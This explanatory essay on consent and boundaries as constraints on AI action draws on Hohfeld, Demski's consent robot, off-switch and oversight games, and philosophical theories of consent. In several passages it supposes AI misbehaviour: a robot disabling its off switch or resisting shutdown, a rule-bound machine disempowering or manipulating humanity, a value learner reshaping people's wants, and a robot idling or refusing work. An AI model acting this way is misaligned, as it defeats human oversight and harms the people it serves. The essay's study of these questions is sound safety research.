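# Consent and permission as formal constraints on AI action

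## What consent changes and what makes it valid

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove a tumour is treating the patient if the patient has agreed, but without that agreement the same operation is an assault. The AI safety researcher davidad uses this example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue about having powerful AI systems respect the boundaries around people. A boundary is the limit of what someone has the say over, such as their body, property, data or accounts. Davidad points out that an AI system that protected bodies but made no provision for consent would stop the operation, and the patient would have no way to permit it.

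One proposal is therefore that an AI system may cross another agent's boundary only with that agent's consent. Philosophers and lawyers worked on consent and rights long before anyone thought of building them into machines. The philosopher William D'Alessandro has urged enthusiasts for boundaries to read the existing work on duties and non-interference "before trying to reinvent everything from scratch".

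### One duty of one person

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) supplied the vocabulary by dividing what people loosely call a "right" into four simpler relations, each paired with a position that someone else holds. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), but use "liberty" for what Hohfeld and the encyclopedia call a "privilege".

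| Relation | A has it when | The other person, B, then has |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | B owes A a duty to do something, or to refrain from it | a duty |
| Liberty | A has no duty to refrain from the act | no claim that A refrain |
| Power | A can change her own or B's claims, duties and other relations | a liability to that change |
| Immunity | B cannot change A's claims, duties and other relations | a disability |

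Claims and liberties determine what people may physically do, while powers and immunities determine who can change that. To consent is to exercise a power, as people also do when they promise, sell or give an order. Philosophers call such powers normative because the holder changes what others may do by expressing an intention to change it. Someone who falls into a canal also gives a passer-by a new duty, but only because they are in trouble, not because they expressed an intention to create one.

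Before the patient consents, she has a claim against the surgeon that he not cut her, and he has a matching duty to her. She has the same claim against everyone else. She has a power over these claims because she can waive any of them. She also has an immunity because, as long as she is a competent adult, neither the surgeon nor a committee of his colleagues can waive them for her.

When the patient consents, she cancels the surgeon's duty to her not to make this incision, so with respect to her he is now at liberty to make it. The porter still has that duty. The surgeon gains neither a duty to operate nor a claim that she go through with the operation. He also cannot transfer his liberty to a stranger, because he cannot waive her claim against the stranger. The patient keeps her say over her body. Her consent is like letting a friend use her computer, which waives her claim, rather than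 abandoning or selling the computer, which would end her claim altogether.

Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty Y owed to X not to do it, a duty that rests on X's own claim. Y then has what Healey calls a directed permission, which means that Y no longer wrongs X by acting. The act may still be impermissible, all things considered. If X offers Y her salad but Y has promised Z not to touch it, Y wrongs Z, but not X, by eating it. If X owns a great painting and lets Y burn it, Y wrongs no one in particular but may still breach a general duty not to destroy great art.

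An act can wrong even the person who consented to it. Healey imagines a patient who agrees to either of two operations. The surgeon believes that one would be much better for her but performs the other. He wrongs her despite her consent, because he also owed her a duty of care that her consent did not waive.

Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity* reports near-universal agreement that valid consent takes an act from impermissible to permissible, and Heidi Hurd wrote in 1996 that it makes an otherwise wrong action right. But Hurd's *The Normative Force of Consent* (2024) says that, on accounts that treat consent as a true permission, consent may not be enough to make the other person's conduct moral, though it removes any claim that the conduct wrongs the person who consented. Hurd contrasts these with accounts on which consent only prevents later complaint about an act that may still be a serious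 wrong. A rule about what an agent may do needs consent of the first kind, which gives permission. If consent only prevented complaint, a patient's consent to surgery would protect the surgeon from a lawsuit, but the incision would be as wrong as it would have been without consent.

Philosophers also disagree about how permission affects the surgeon's reasoning. Michelle Dempsey, whom Healey discusses, holds that consent lets a person disregard certain reasons, such as the pain the act will cause the consenter. Healey thinks this mistakes the structure of the duty. In his view, a duty that answers to someone's claim counts against an act and also excludes some of the reasons for doing it, and consent removes that exclusion. Healey's view seems to fit the two operations better, since the surgeon was free to cut but still had to consider what cutting would do to the patient.

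### What people mistake for consent

Consenting to an operation is different from wanting it. A patient may want surgery but not have signed the consent form, or may sign it while dreading the surgery. Philosophers disagree about whether a private decision to agree could be enough for consent, but medical practice requires some expression of it in behaviour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. This can be as simple as holding out an arm to a nurse.

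Even if someone confidently predicts that a patient would agree, she has not used her power to consent. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), separates three things called hypothetical consent: what fully rational people would accept, what real people could or would have accepted if pressed, and what they would have accepted had they been able to answer. He regards only the last as a justification by consent, and his example is the treatment of an unconscious casualty. The others are ways of arguing that an arrangement is good, or at least acceptable, whatever anybody agreed to. The distinction may soon matter more in hospitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent foresees patients refusing a treatment even though an algorithm or language model reliably predicts that people like them will be glad to have had it.

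Silence sometimes does amount to consent. When a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't object, a shared convention makes that silence count as consent. Simmons requires a clear choice, free of coercion, in which keeping quiet is itself a meaningful act. Without such a convention, silence shows very little. Someone who dies without a card forbidding organ removal may never have thought about it, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot object. Some schemes treat people as consenting until they opt out. Their defenders call this presumed consent, a phrase that some bioethicists reject as a fiction.

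The benefit of a treatment is a reason to offer it, but it doesn't replace the patient's consent. If a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, doctors must respect her refusal even if she may die as a result, every physician recommends the transfusion, and she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind.

### Validity and scope

A person can appear to consent without waiving any right. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right, and writers on medical ethics usually name three conditions for it. The person consenting must be competent, so a patient who nods at a form while delirious with fever has waived nothing. She must be adequately informed, so her consent is not valid if the surgeon has hidden the chance that she will lose her voice. She must also be free, unlike a prisoner who agrees to an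 injection because the guards will otherwise withhold his food.

Simmons also requires that the giver intend to change what the other person may do, and that the content of the consent be acceptable. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however informed and willing the person who made it. On that view, some boundaries remain even when the person they protect consents to removing them, and a theory that rests everything on consent has to justify those boundaries some other way.

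The three standard conditions also come in degrees, and medical practice demands more of each as the stakes rise. A surgeon must explain much more than a nurse drawing blood, who need not describe the remote risks of a clean needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that a single threshold misrepresents the need for informed consent. This complicates writing consent as a formal condition that an act either meets or fails, because someone has to make a moral decision about how much understanding is enough for each kind of act.

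Refusal has to meet a much lower standard than consent does. If a competent man refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him, his refusal is uninformed. Current practice still forbids doctors from restraining him and operating.

The scope of consent, meaning which acts valid consent covers, is a separate question from whether the consent is valid. People consent to an act under some description of it. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles in a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for the doctor's gratification. According to *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021), philosophers still debate what fixes the boundaries of such a permission.

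### The rule for an AI system

As a rule, the AI proposal is short: no act that crosses B's boundary unless B has validly consented to an act of that kind. Since B can be anyone whom the act reaches, the full form has to range over people:

> The system may do φ only if every B whose boundary φ crosses has given a valid consent whose scope includes φ.

The "only if" makes consent necessary but not sufficient. An act that meets this condition can still be wrong for other reasons, as burning the painting may be.

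The rule also limits the system's own actions, rather than giving it the goal of reducing violations everywhere. Davidad has sketched a system that does have such a goal, a "night-watchman" AI that provides basic security for its citizens. Its utility is the minimum, across all citizens, of how well their boundaries have held and how fully their basic access to natural resources has been met, so large gains for many people cannot make up for a violation of the worst-off person. But a watchman has to restrain attackers without their consent, so combining it with the consent rule requires an exception for defence and a principle to keep that exception small.

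Much of the rule's appeal comes from how little of ethics it takes in. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a post that gathers davidad's statements on the subject, starts from the difficulty of getting the whole of human values into the first very capable AI. A smaller part might be enough to prevent catastrophe, with the rest left for later. Davidad calls defending boundaries "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". He hopes to find some property Q of the system's predicted futures that sits between two extremes:

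> everything humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Q would be much weaker than a complete morality and much stronger than bare survival. The hope rests on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which holds that possible futures have some set of features, each understandable to humans and scored at zero or below, for which existential safety is very likely when all the scores are near zero.

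How much work the rule saves depends on whether someone can find the boundaries without a theory of values. Davidad agrees in the dialogue that Markov blankets might do this. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, much as skin does. Once you know their state, the outside gives no further information about the inside. The idea suits violence and infection, which come from outside, but not cancer, which grows inside the blanket, a limitation acknowledged in an April 2023 explanation of davidad's plan. A guardian that tracked only blankets would therefore ignore a tumour and block the surgeon trying to remove it. Davidad also accepts that safety requires more than boundaries, probably including clean air and clean water.

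Property and accounts are even harder for the approach to handle, because law and custom set their boundaries, which vary from place to place. A reader of the dialogue raised this point and also asked how much ethanol one person may feed another before it counts as a crossing, and whether exhaled carbon dioxide counts as one, which are questions people don't settle by measuring where a body ends.

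The rule's other attraction is that it leaves the decision with the person it affects. Medical training hardly prepares doctors to know what a patient cares about outside medicine, and a machine that serves strangers is no better prepared. The machine doesn't have to work out whether a patient would trade her voice for two more years of life if it can ask her and abide by her answer. But it still has to judge whether her answer is valid, which brings back some of the difficulty the rule was meant to avoid. Ramana Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, illustrates this with a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will say in any setting the babysitter might arrange. The babysitter can then produce any sign of the child's wishes, even by accident.

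Few people have written about consent in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Forum's page *Consent*, which JenniferRM last updated in March 2026, lists three posts: Kumar's, one by Andrew Critch, and an older one by Abram Demski about a robot that acts only on informed consent. Davidad credits Critch with the mathematics of boundaries. He would prefer Critch's larger idea of boundary protocols, which would let a patient open her boundary to the surgeon, but wrote that he could not yet see how to fill in the mathematical details.

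## A robot that acts only on informed consent

In *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, Abram Demski imagines owning a robot that acts only on informed consent. He offers it as a rough alternative to ambitious value learning, the plan to build an AI system that works out what people value and then optimises for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, listed the piece among new research posts in its *February 2019 Newsletter*.

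Demski starts with a golem that suffers terribly and constantly but says it wants to go on living. Someone who would kill it out of kindness cares about pleasure and pain, while someone who would spare it may care about what it prefers. Andrew Forrester, who discussed the case with Demski, opposed killing the golem for a different reason. He thought that whether it lived was no one else's business, though one could give it a convenient means of suicide.

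A second golem hates its existence and would prefer to die, but can't admit this to itself and thinks it loves life. With enough thought, it might eventually realize the truth. A helper who satisfies its preferences has a reason to kill it, since it really prefers death. A helper who respects its autonomy leaves it alive and may talk with it about what it wants, but doesn't try to convince it that it wants to die.

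### Waiting for the owner to read the booklet

Like the second helper, Demski's robot acts only on its owner's informed consent. At first it sits in the house and does nothing, which needs no further permission because the owner put it there. But it also has to watch her to infer what she consents to, and watching may itself need consent. It starts out fairly sure that she knows she is being watched and agrees to it, because the packaging carried prominent warnings, but it may shut itself off if it infers that she doesn't understand.

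The robot stays idle until it is confident that its user has read the instruction booklet. The booklet recommends that she first say, "I consent to discuss the meaning of my commands with you, the robot." This permits the robot to ask what a command means and to warn her of consequences she may have missed. If she skips this step, the robot will often do nothing and won't explain why. A second command, "Let's discuss how we can work together," permits broader questions about what she likes and where she struggles, and lets the robot suggest ways to help. At some point it will probably ask whether she wants it to stay this forthcoming in future.

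Even then, the robot doesn't pry in this first conversation, though the questions that would reveal the most about her values and troubles might be the most useful. Many people are uncomfortable discussing certain subjects, and agreeing to talk about housework doesn't mean agreeing to discuss those. The robot also has to be careful about what it infers, because she may reveal enough for it to work out things she never meant to share. Asking whether a subject is off limits can also be unwelcome, so the robot avoids some subjects until she raises them. Demski is unsure whether it may gently encourage her to open up. The booklet could warn owners that it will, so that they consent to the encouragement too.

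### What the owner has to say and understand

Demski considers requiring an explicit yes for everything, though it might seem safer, so impractical that it is almost meaningless. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in her coffee should just add the cream. Taken literally, the requirement would make her approve every motor command, from extending the arm to tilting the jug. People can also convey agreement without words, and a glance may be enough between people who know each other. An explicit yes can also fail to show consent, as when someone says it under duress.

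The best argument for explicit consent is that it leaves less room for misunderstanding. Demski's remedy is to make the robot more certain of consent before it does anything important. He doesn't write the rule as a formula, but it comes to this:

> The robot does an action φ only if Pr(the owner gives informed consent to φ, given what the robot has observed) ≥ t(φ). The threshold t(φ) rises with the importance of φ.

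For cream, the threshold t might be low enough that the owner's habits are sufficient evidence of consent. For selling the house, t would be so high that in practice only an explicit yes could meet it. Demski admits that measuring importance creates safety concerns of its own. A robot that underestimates an act's importance will also require too little evidence that its owner agreed to it.

Consent must also be informed, but nobody can foresee every consequence of an errand. If the robot walks to the shop for bananas, it slightly disturbs the air, and over time this changes which hurricanes form and which cities they destroy. The owner doesn't need to know this, because hurricanes will destroy cities whatever she decides, and the errand makes no foreseeable difference to the overall pattern. But if the robot chose its steps so that the resulting storms caused an economic collapse that would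 otherwise not have happened, she would have to consent to that separately, because it would be a significant and unexpected consequence.

The owner has to understand foreseeable changes to things that matter, so the robot needs some account of what matters. The size of the physical changes can't be the test, because they may be just as large in both cases. Demski notes the resemblance to impact measures, attempts to quantify how much an AI system changes the world so that designers can penalise large changes.

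Demski also raises cases that his rule handles badly. People take protesting animals to the vet, and children need help that they can't consent to, so a robot that fully respected autonomy might be unable to change a nappy. Other principles may apply where someone lacks the capacity for informed consent. But adults may also be unable to understand some consequences of a very capable machine's actions, and he asks whether the robot should then optimise for their preferences, as a value learner would. He also doesn't know how a robot could get consent from all humans, though it might need to ask only the people affected by an action.

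### Robots that ask because they are unsure

Other designs also have robots ask before acting, but only to find out what people want. In an assistance game, the robot tries to maximise the human's payoff without knowing exactly what that payoff is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell formalised this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he regards the off-switch game as an assistance game.

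In that game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot has thought of an act worth U to the human but doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore beats the better of the other two options by

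Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. Neither can be negative, so if the human is rational and asking has no downside, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks the act could either help or harm.

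Suppose the robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that this would be worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.3 probability that it would be worth −20 because the box holds letters she wants to keep. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot asks and she answers reliably, it throws the papers out only in the good case, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, minus the burden of interrupting her. The robot therefore asks as long as that burden is less than 7 − 1 = 6.

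If p is the probability that the act is good, acting without asking has an expected value of 30p − 20, and asking first has an expected value of 10p. When p is above two thirds, acting without asking is better than doing nothing, and the gain from asking first is 20(1 − p), which shrinks as the robot grows more confident.

| Probability that the act is good | Worth of acting unasked | Worth of asking, at no cost | Gain from asking |
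|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 |

If an interruption reduces the payoff by 0.5, the robot stops asking once p passes 0.975. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise show that the robot's incentive to wait shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does. In the assistance game, the owner's answer matters only as evidence of what is good for her, so a robot that already has enough evidence can act without asking.

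Under a consent rule, the robot may not throw out the papers without asking, however high p is. The papers are hers, so her answer changes what the robot may do even if the robot learns nothing new from it. At p = 0.999, asking lowers the consenting robot's return by 0.5 to prevent an expected loss of 0.02, and if the robot can't reach her, it gives up an act with an expected worth of 9.97. But the rule also gives her some protection against an overconfident robot. If the robot believes p is 0.999 when it is really 0.7, the assistance robot throws out the papers without asking, for an average return of 1, while the consenting robot asks and averages 6.5.

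Demski's robot still relies on confidence, but it must be confident that the owner of the papers agreed to lose them, not just that she would be glad to. Even if it is 99.9 per cent sure she would be glad, it has only predicted her wishes. Seeing her put the box of papers beside the bin gives it some evidence that she agreed. The protection depends on the robot distinguishing this evidence from its predictions, which is hard when it has to infer consent from conduct.

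Both designs also work poorly when people answer badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. In the papers' example, if the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting without asking unless she is wrong nearly half the time. But a robot that is 99 per cent sure should stop consulting her once she errs about 2 per cent of the time, even if asking carries no penalty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

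Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and more so when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

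Assistance games also assume that people's preferences are static, as Hadfield-Menell acknowledged in an interview summarised in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. In a post covered in the same issue, Rohin Shah argues that a robot unsure of its goal should treat an attempt to shut it down as strong evidence that it was doing something very bad. It might still prevent the shutdown, but it would at least stop what it was doing. This holds only if the true goal is among those the robot considers possible, and Shah thinks it probably won't be in practice.

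### Learning when to ask

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human with limited rationality who sends messages about her preferences to an AI system, which then acts for her. In this model, the system again leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The paper also gives more attention than earlier work to the cost of messages, and analyses how this cost changes the best strategies.

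Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model a longer relationship between a human and an AI agent. At every step the agent either acts or asks, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust it or to oversee it. The human reviews an act only if the agent asks while the human is overseeing, and can then approve the act, replace it or shut the agent down. If the agent asks while the human is trusting, the act goes ahead, so an unreviewed request has the same effect as an approved one. Overman and Bayati write that an agent "must be willing to take actions without permission to be practical for automation".

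Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if the agent does better by switching from asking to acting in a given situation, the switch can't leave the human worse off. The first condition is that asking is a burden to the agent. The second is that the game has a shared potential function, so whenever either player changes strategy, that player's gain or loss equals the change in a single function common to both. They don't claim that these conditions arise naturally. Designers have to set the burdens and penalties to meet them.

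Overman and Bayati first tested the idea on a grid with lava, where the agent's original route was efficient but unsafe. The human didn't know where the agent was going and could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the agent learned to ask, and the human to oversee, only near the lava, and the agent reached its goal without a violation. They then trained two language models, as agent and human, on simulated tasks with vague instructions, where an assistant might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock or make a trade without confirming the details. Training reduced safety violations in these tasks too.

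These results bear on when an agent should interrupt its supervisor, which any usable consent rule has to settle. They are less helpful for deciding whose permission the agent needs, because the guarantee covers the human overseer's payoff. Locking a guest out of the house counts only to the extent that it affects that payoff.

### Autonomy as one more value

A commenter on Demski's post asked why autonomy needs a separate rule, since a system that learned human values perfectly would learn that people value their autonomy and would respect it. The commenter also asked why autonomy should be imposed on people who don't value it. *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone can value autonomy and still be a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, by optimising for something other than welfare.

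Demski replied that the same argument would make corrigibility unnecessary. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, and a perfect value learner would do so if people wanted it to. Designers still want corrigibility as a separate safeguard in case the value learning goes wrong. He thinks respect for autonomy is useful for the same reason. If people have to understand what they are asking for, a system is less likely to grant a request in a disastrous way they never imagined. The rule also makes it harder for a value learner to change what people want so that they are easier to satisfy, since doing so usually involves fooling them.

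The reader objected that people want autonomy for its own sake but want corrigibility only as a means to other things, so a value learner would pick up autonomy but not corrigibility. The reader then granted that autonomy could serve here as a safeguard, but noted that the approach shares several problems with other designs that don't pursue a goal. The reply seems right about imperfect systems. If autonomy is just one more quantity a system has learned, a system that misjudges how much its owner values her privacy will also misjudge how much weight to give her autonomy, whereas a separate rule can still stop it.

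Another commenter thought informed consent might be easier to learn than human values as a whole because it is less complex. But the commenter also thought that a system merely limited by consent has no reason to improve its understanding of consent, whereas a somewhat corrigible system has a reason to become more corrigible, since people would prefer that.

Demski concedes that his approach inherits essentially all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, and perhaps more. To know whether its owner's consent is informed, the robot has to infer what she believes, and to know whether she consents at all, it has to infer what she wants. People's behaviour is an unreliable guide to both. According to the Alignment Newsletter, anyone inferring values from behaviour has to correct for people's systematic biases, which is hard and subject to an impossibility result. However, the consent robot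 needs these inferences for a narrower purpose, and if it is unsure about the box of papers, it can leave the box where it is.

### When a prohibition is dangerous

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro doubts that moral rules of this kind would make a powerful system safe. Deontological theories hold that duties don't depend mainly on how good the consequences are. Most rights-based versions forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Some philosophers infer that having children is wrong, because every life contains serious harms and nobody can consent to being born. They argue that remaining childless wrongs no one, since people who never exist have no rights.

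Few people accept the conclusion, but a machine might act on it. If it predicted that humans would use it to create vast numbers of new people, and its goal was to minimise its own future violations by any means, it might kill or disempower everyone first. If it had to reach that goal without committing violations in the process, it could try persuasion, and D’Alessandro points out that it might need to convince only a few leaders.

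The first danger arises when a robot treats the rule as a target. Demski's rule instead limits each act, so his robot can always comply by doing nothing. But D'Alessandro notes that people would probably replace a machine that refused much of its work, and the machine might treat itself as responsible for what its replacement did. Demski's robot also may not try to change its owner's mind unless she has understood and agreed to that. D'Alessandro's worry about persuasion still applies to any conversation she permits, because rational persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation when the speaker has superhuman skill.

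Libertarian deontology, which rests on self-ownership and duties not to interfere, is closest to Demski's idea. D'Alessandro thinks it may escape some of these problems, since creating a person isn't obviously a wrongful use of that person. But he suggests that an AI might acquire, with every seller's consent, a large share of the resources civilisation depends on and then refuse to sell them at affordable prices.

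His most direct challenge to a consent rule is that almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a machine that may take no such chance can do nothing. Designers can set a threshold of acceptable risk, as Demski does for confidence in consent, but any threshold is arbitrary. It also gives the machine no way to choose between two acts that both exceed it, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. Demski's robot avoids such choices while it sits in the living room, but suppose it is driving a car when the brakes fail, and whichever way it steers, it will hit someone who never agreed to the risk. The consent rule then forbids every option and gives the robot no reason to hit one person rather than five.

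## A vaccination on a steamship: whether consent is a state of mind or an act

Mary O'Brien sailed from Queenstown to Boston on a Cunard steamship. Boston let emigrants land only if they held a certificate from the ship's medical officer showing that they were protected against smallpox. Anyone without one faced quarantine or vaccination by the port physician. Notices around the ship explained this in several languages and said that the ship's surgeon would vaccinate anyone who needed it.

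By O'Brien's own account, about 200 women gathered below deck, and she understood from their talk that the surgeon was going to vaccinate them. She stood about 15 feet away and watched them file past him. When her turn came, he looked at her arm and found no vaccination mark. She told him an earlier vaccination had left none, and he answered that he should vaccinate her again. She held up her arm and he vaccinated her. She never told him she didn't want it, and she later used his certificate at quarantine.

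O'Brien sued Cunard for assault and lost. In *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co* (1891), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that the surgeon was justified if her behaviour indicated consent, "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been". Justice Knowlton wrote that the surgeon could judge whether she consented "only by her overt acts and the manifestations of her feelings".

This reasoning doesn't separate whether O'Brien consented from whether the surgeon could be blamed for thinking she had. If raising her arm was itself an act of consent, he did not wrong her. If consent is a state of mind, raising her arm was only evidence of it, and he may have wronged her through an honest mistake. The court didn't have to choose between these views, because its rule justified him either way. But anyone designing a machine limited by consent does have to choose, because they must specify what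 the machine should check for.

### Consent in the mind

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, holds that consent is a mental state and requires no observable conduct, though it has no moral force if it results from youth, insanity or duress. She takes this state to be an intention that the other person do the act. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, takes it to be waiving one's objection to the act. Alexander's account fits reluctant patients better, since someone can permit an operation she hopes will never happen.

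On this view, a person can do wrong without being to blame. Hurd imagines a woman who has sex with a man because she mistakes him for Robert Redford. She hasn't consented to sex with this man, but if she gave every appearance of consent, he may be innocent of any crime.

A person can also be to blame without having wronged anyone. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend this with the case of Sue, who wants to have sex with Sam but physically resists because she fears he will think less of her if she seems willing. Sam carries on. If he believed there was a significant risk that she was unwilling, they say, he acted culpably and a court might convict him of an attempted crime, but he did not wrong her. It is hard to accept this conclusion for the sake of the theory.

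Alexander supports the mental-state view by comparing consent to abandoning property. Jane leaves a lawnmower in her driveway, having decided never to claim it again. If Jim takes it, thinking it is still hers, he has attempted theft but hasn't stolen anything. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, doubts that a private decision is enough even to abandon property. If Harriet leaves a scarf at a party, decides it isn't worth collecting, then changes her mind and messages the host, she still seems entitled to it. The comparison also assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, points out that philosophers who model consent on abandonment have already assumed that consent needs no communication, while those who model it on promising have assumed that it does.

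*Consent and Normativity* defends the mental-state view with more ordinary examples. A host posts a letter on Monday saying that a friend may stay, and the friend reads it on Wednesday. The host seems to have consented on Monday. A research volunteer also seems to have consented even if the signed form gets lost. These examples show that consent can take effect before the other person learns of it, but the host and the volunteer have both already acted, by writing a letter and signing a form. A better example for the mental-state view is a paralysed patient with a clear mind, who decides in favour of an operation but can't tell the surgeon.

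### Consent as something people do

According to behavioural theories, consent requires an outward act. Dougherty holds that consent always needs public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high, the behaviour must also communicate the consent. Some philosophers call consent a performative, meaning an utterance that does what it describes, as "I promise" does. Victor Tadros thinks an attempt to communicate is enough, even if it gives the other person no evidence, but Dougherty is not persuaded.

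David Owens, whom Renzo places among the behavioural theorists, argues that people would want such a power because they have an interest in deciding whether an act wrongs them, apart from any interest in whether it happens. For example, someone might lend her car to a friend as a gesture of friendship without caring whether the friend drives it.

Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, argues that behaviour alone is not enough for consent. A man asks to kiss a woman's hand, and she nods and holds it out. Normally this gives him permission. But if he has threatened to kill her unless she agrees, or is impersonating her lover, the same gesture does not give him permission. Manson suggests that this is because the right mental act is missing. A behavioural theorist could reply that she does consent in both cases, but that the threat or deception makes her consent invalid.

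Hybrid theories require both an inner decision and behaviour that expresses it. Manson rejects these too, because they treat the nod as a report of something that has already happened in the mind. He compares consent to a military order. Telling someone that the rain has stopped gives him a reason to lower his umbrella, but only by drawing his attention to a fact. A colonel who orders an attack creates a new duty, and she means to create it by getting her soldiers to recognise that this is what she intends. Consent removes a duty in a similar way. For A to permit B to do φ, on Manson's account:

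1. A intends to change B's reasons concerning φ.
2. A intends B to recognise that intention.
3. A intends the change to depend on B's recognising it.
4. A does something aimed at carrying out these intentions.

A person can't consent in this sense just by thinking it, because she would be trying to get someone to recognise her intention while giving him nothing to recognise. But the attempt doesn't have to succeed. If she leaves a note letting a friend borrow her motorcycle, and the friend takes it without seeing the note, the friend is blameworthy but hasn't wronged her.

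Manson also imagines a surgeon who receives a signed consent form and thanks the patient for the information, which he will consider when deciding whether he may operate. He mistakes her signature for one more piece of evidence, when by signing she was settling whether he may operate. The robot in an assistance game treats its owner's answer in much the same way.

### Two wrongs, and consent that leaves something owing

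Keiser (2022) argues in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that both camps are partly right. People have a duty not to do certain things to others against their will, and a separate duty not to run an unjustified risk of doing so. Inner willingness meets the first duty, because the act is then not against the person's will. Outward signs of willingness can meet the second by making the risk acceptable. Neither is always enough on its own.

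Mental-state theorists reply that risking that the person is unwilling is culpable but wrongs nobody if the person turns out to be willing. Keiser answers that taking the risk can itself wrong the person. Someone who points a partly loaded gun at a woman's head and pulls the trigger, not knowing which chamber holds the bullet, has wronged her even if the gun only clicks.

Keiser also thinks hybrid theories demand too much. In one example, Mona wakes Lisa, her long-term partner, with a kiss. Lisa is willing, and although she has given no sign of it that morning, their history gives Mona good enough evidence. If they were near-strangers, the same silence would leave too much risk that Lisa was unwilling.

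Renzo's account is more relational, since it also depends on what the person receiving consent does. Consent protects the giver from being a victim and gives the receiver a fair chance to avoid becoming a wrongdoer. Renzo imagines a parent watching through a security camera as an estranged son goes to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't reach him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so privately decides to let him have the money. Renzo counts this as consent but considers it defective, because the parent decided in response to the son's conduct, when the decision should have guided that conduct. The son hasn't stolen, but he may still owe an apology or an explanation, even though the parent has no claim to one. In the ideal case, the giver decides and the receiver acts in response to signs of that decision.

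### Silence, insincerity and the wrong button

The theories disagree most clearly when a person's mind and behaviour don't match. Suppose an app needs a woman's permission to copy her photographs. She might be willing but say nothing, say yes while inwardly refusing, or press "Allow" when she meant to press "Cancel".

| View | Willing but silent | Says yes, inwardly refuses | Hits "Allow" by mistake |
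|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Permission | No permission | No permission |
| Behaviour alone | No permission | Permission | Permission |
| Hybrid | No permission | No permission | No permission |
| Manson | No permission | Permission | No permission |
| Keiser | Permission if the evidence is good enough | Still a wrong, perhaps a blameless one | Still a wrong, perhaps a blameless one |
| Renzo | Full consent if the other responds to signs of her decision, otherwise defective | No consent, but she loses her claim if she misled the other on purpose | No consent, though she may sometimes lose her claim |

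Some acts done without permission are worse than others. Dougherty discusses two shy people who both want to have sex but never say so. He thinks it is impermissible for them to go ahead, but much less serious than sex against someone's will. He suggests the law could leave the lesser wrong unpunished, or make it a separate offence with a lighter penalty.

An insincere yes is a hard case for any theory of consent. In Manson's example, a woman tries to please her boss by offering a ride on her vintage motorcycle, which she believes doesn't work. It does work, and the boss rides it. Manson thinks the boss had permission. A mental-state theorist might say that the woman took a gamble and so consented on the condition that the motorcycle worked. Manson replies that she might have disabled it herself to make the offer safe, in which case she would hardly have intended to let the boss ride it if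 it worked.

But the case is also a problem for Manson's own theory, which requires her to intend to change what her boss may do. As Manson describes it, she only wants her boss to believe she intends this. Renzo's explanation seems better. People who deliberately mislead others into thinking they have consented lose the right to complain, because otherwise they could turn honest people into wrongdoers by lying to them.

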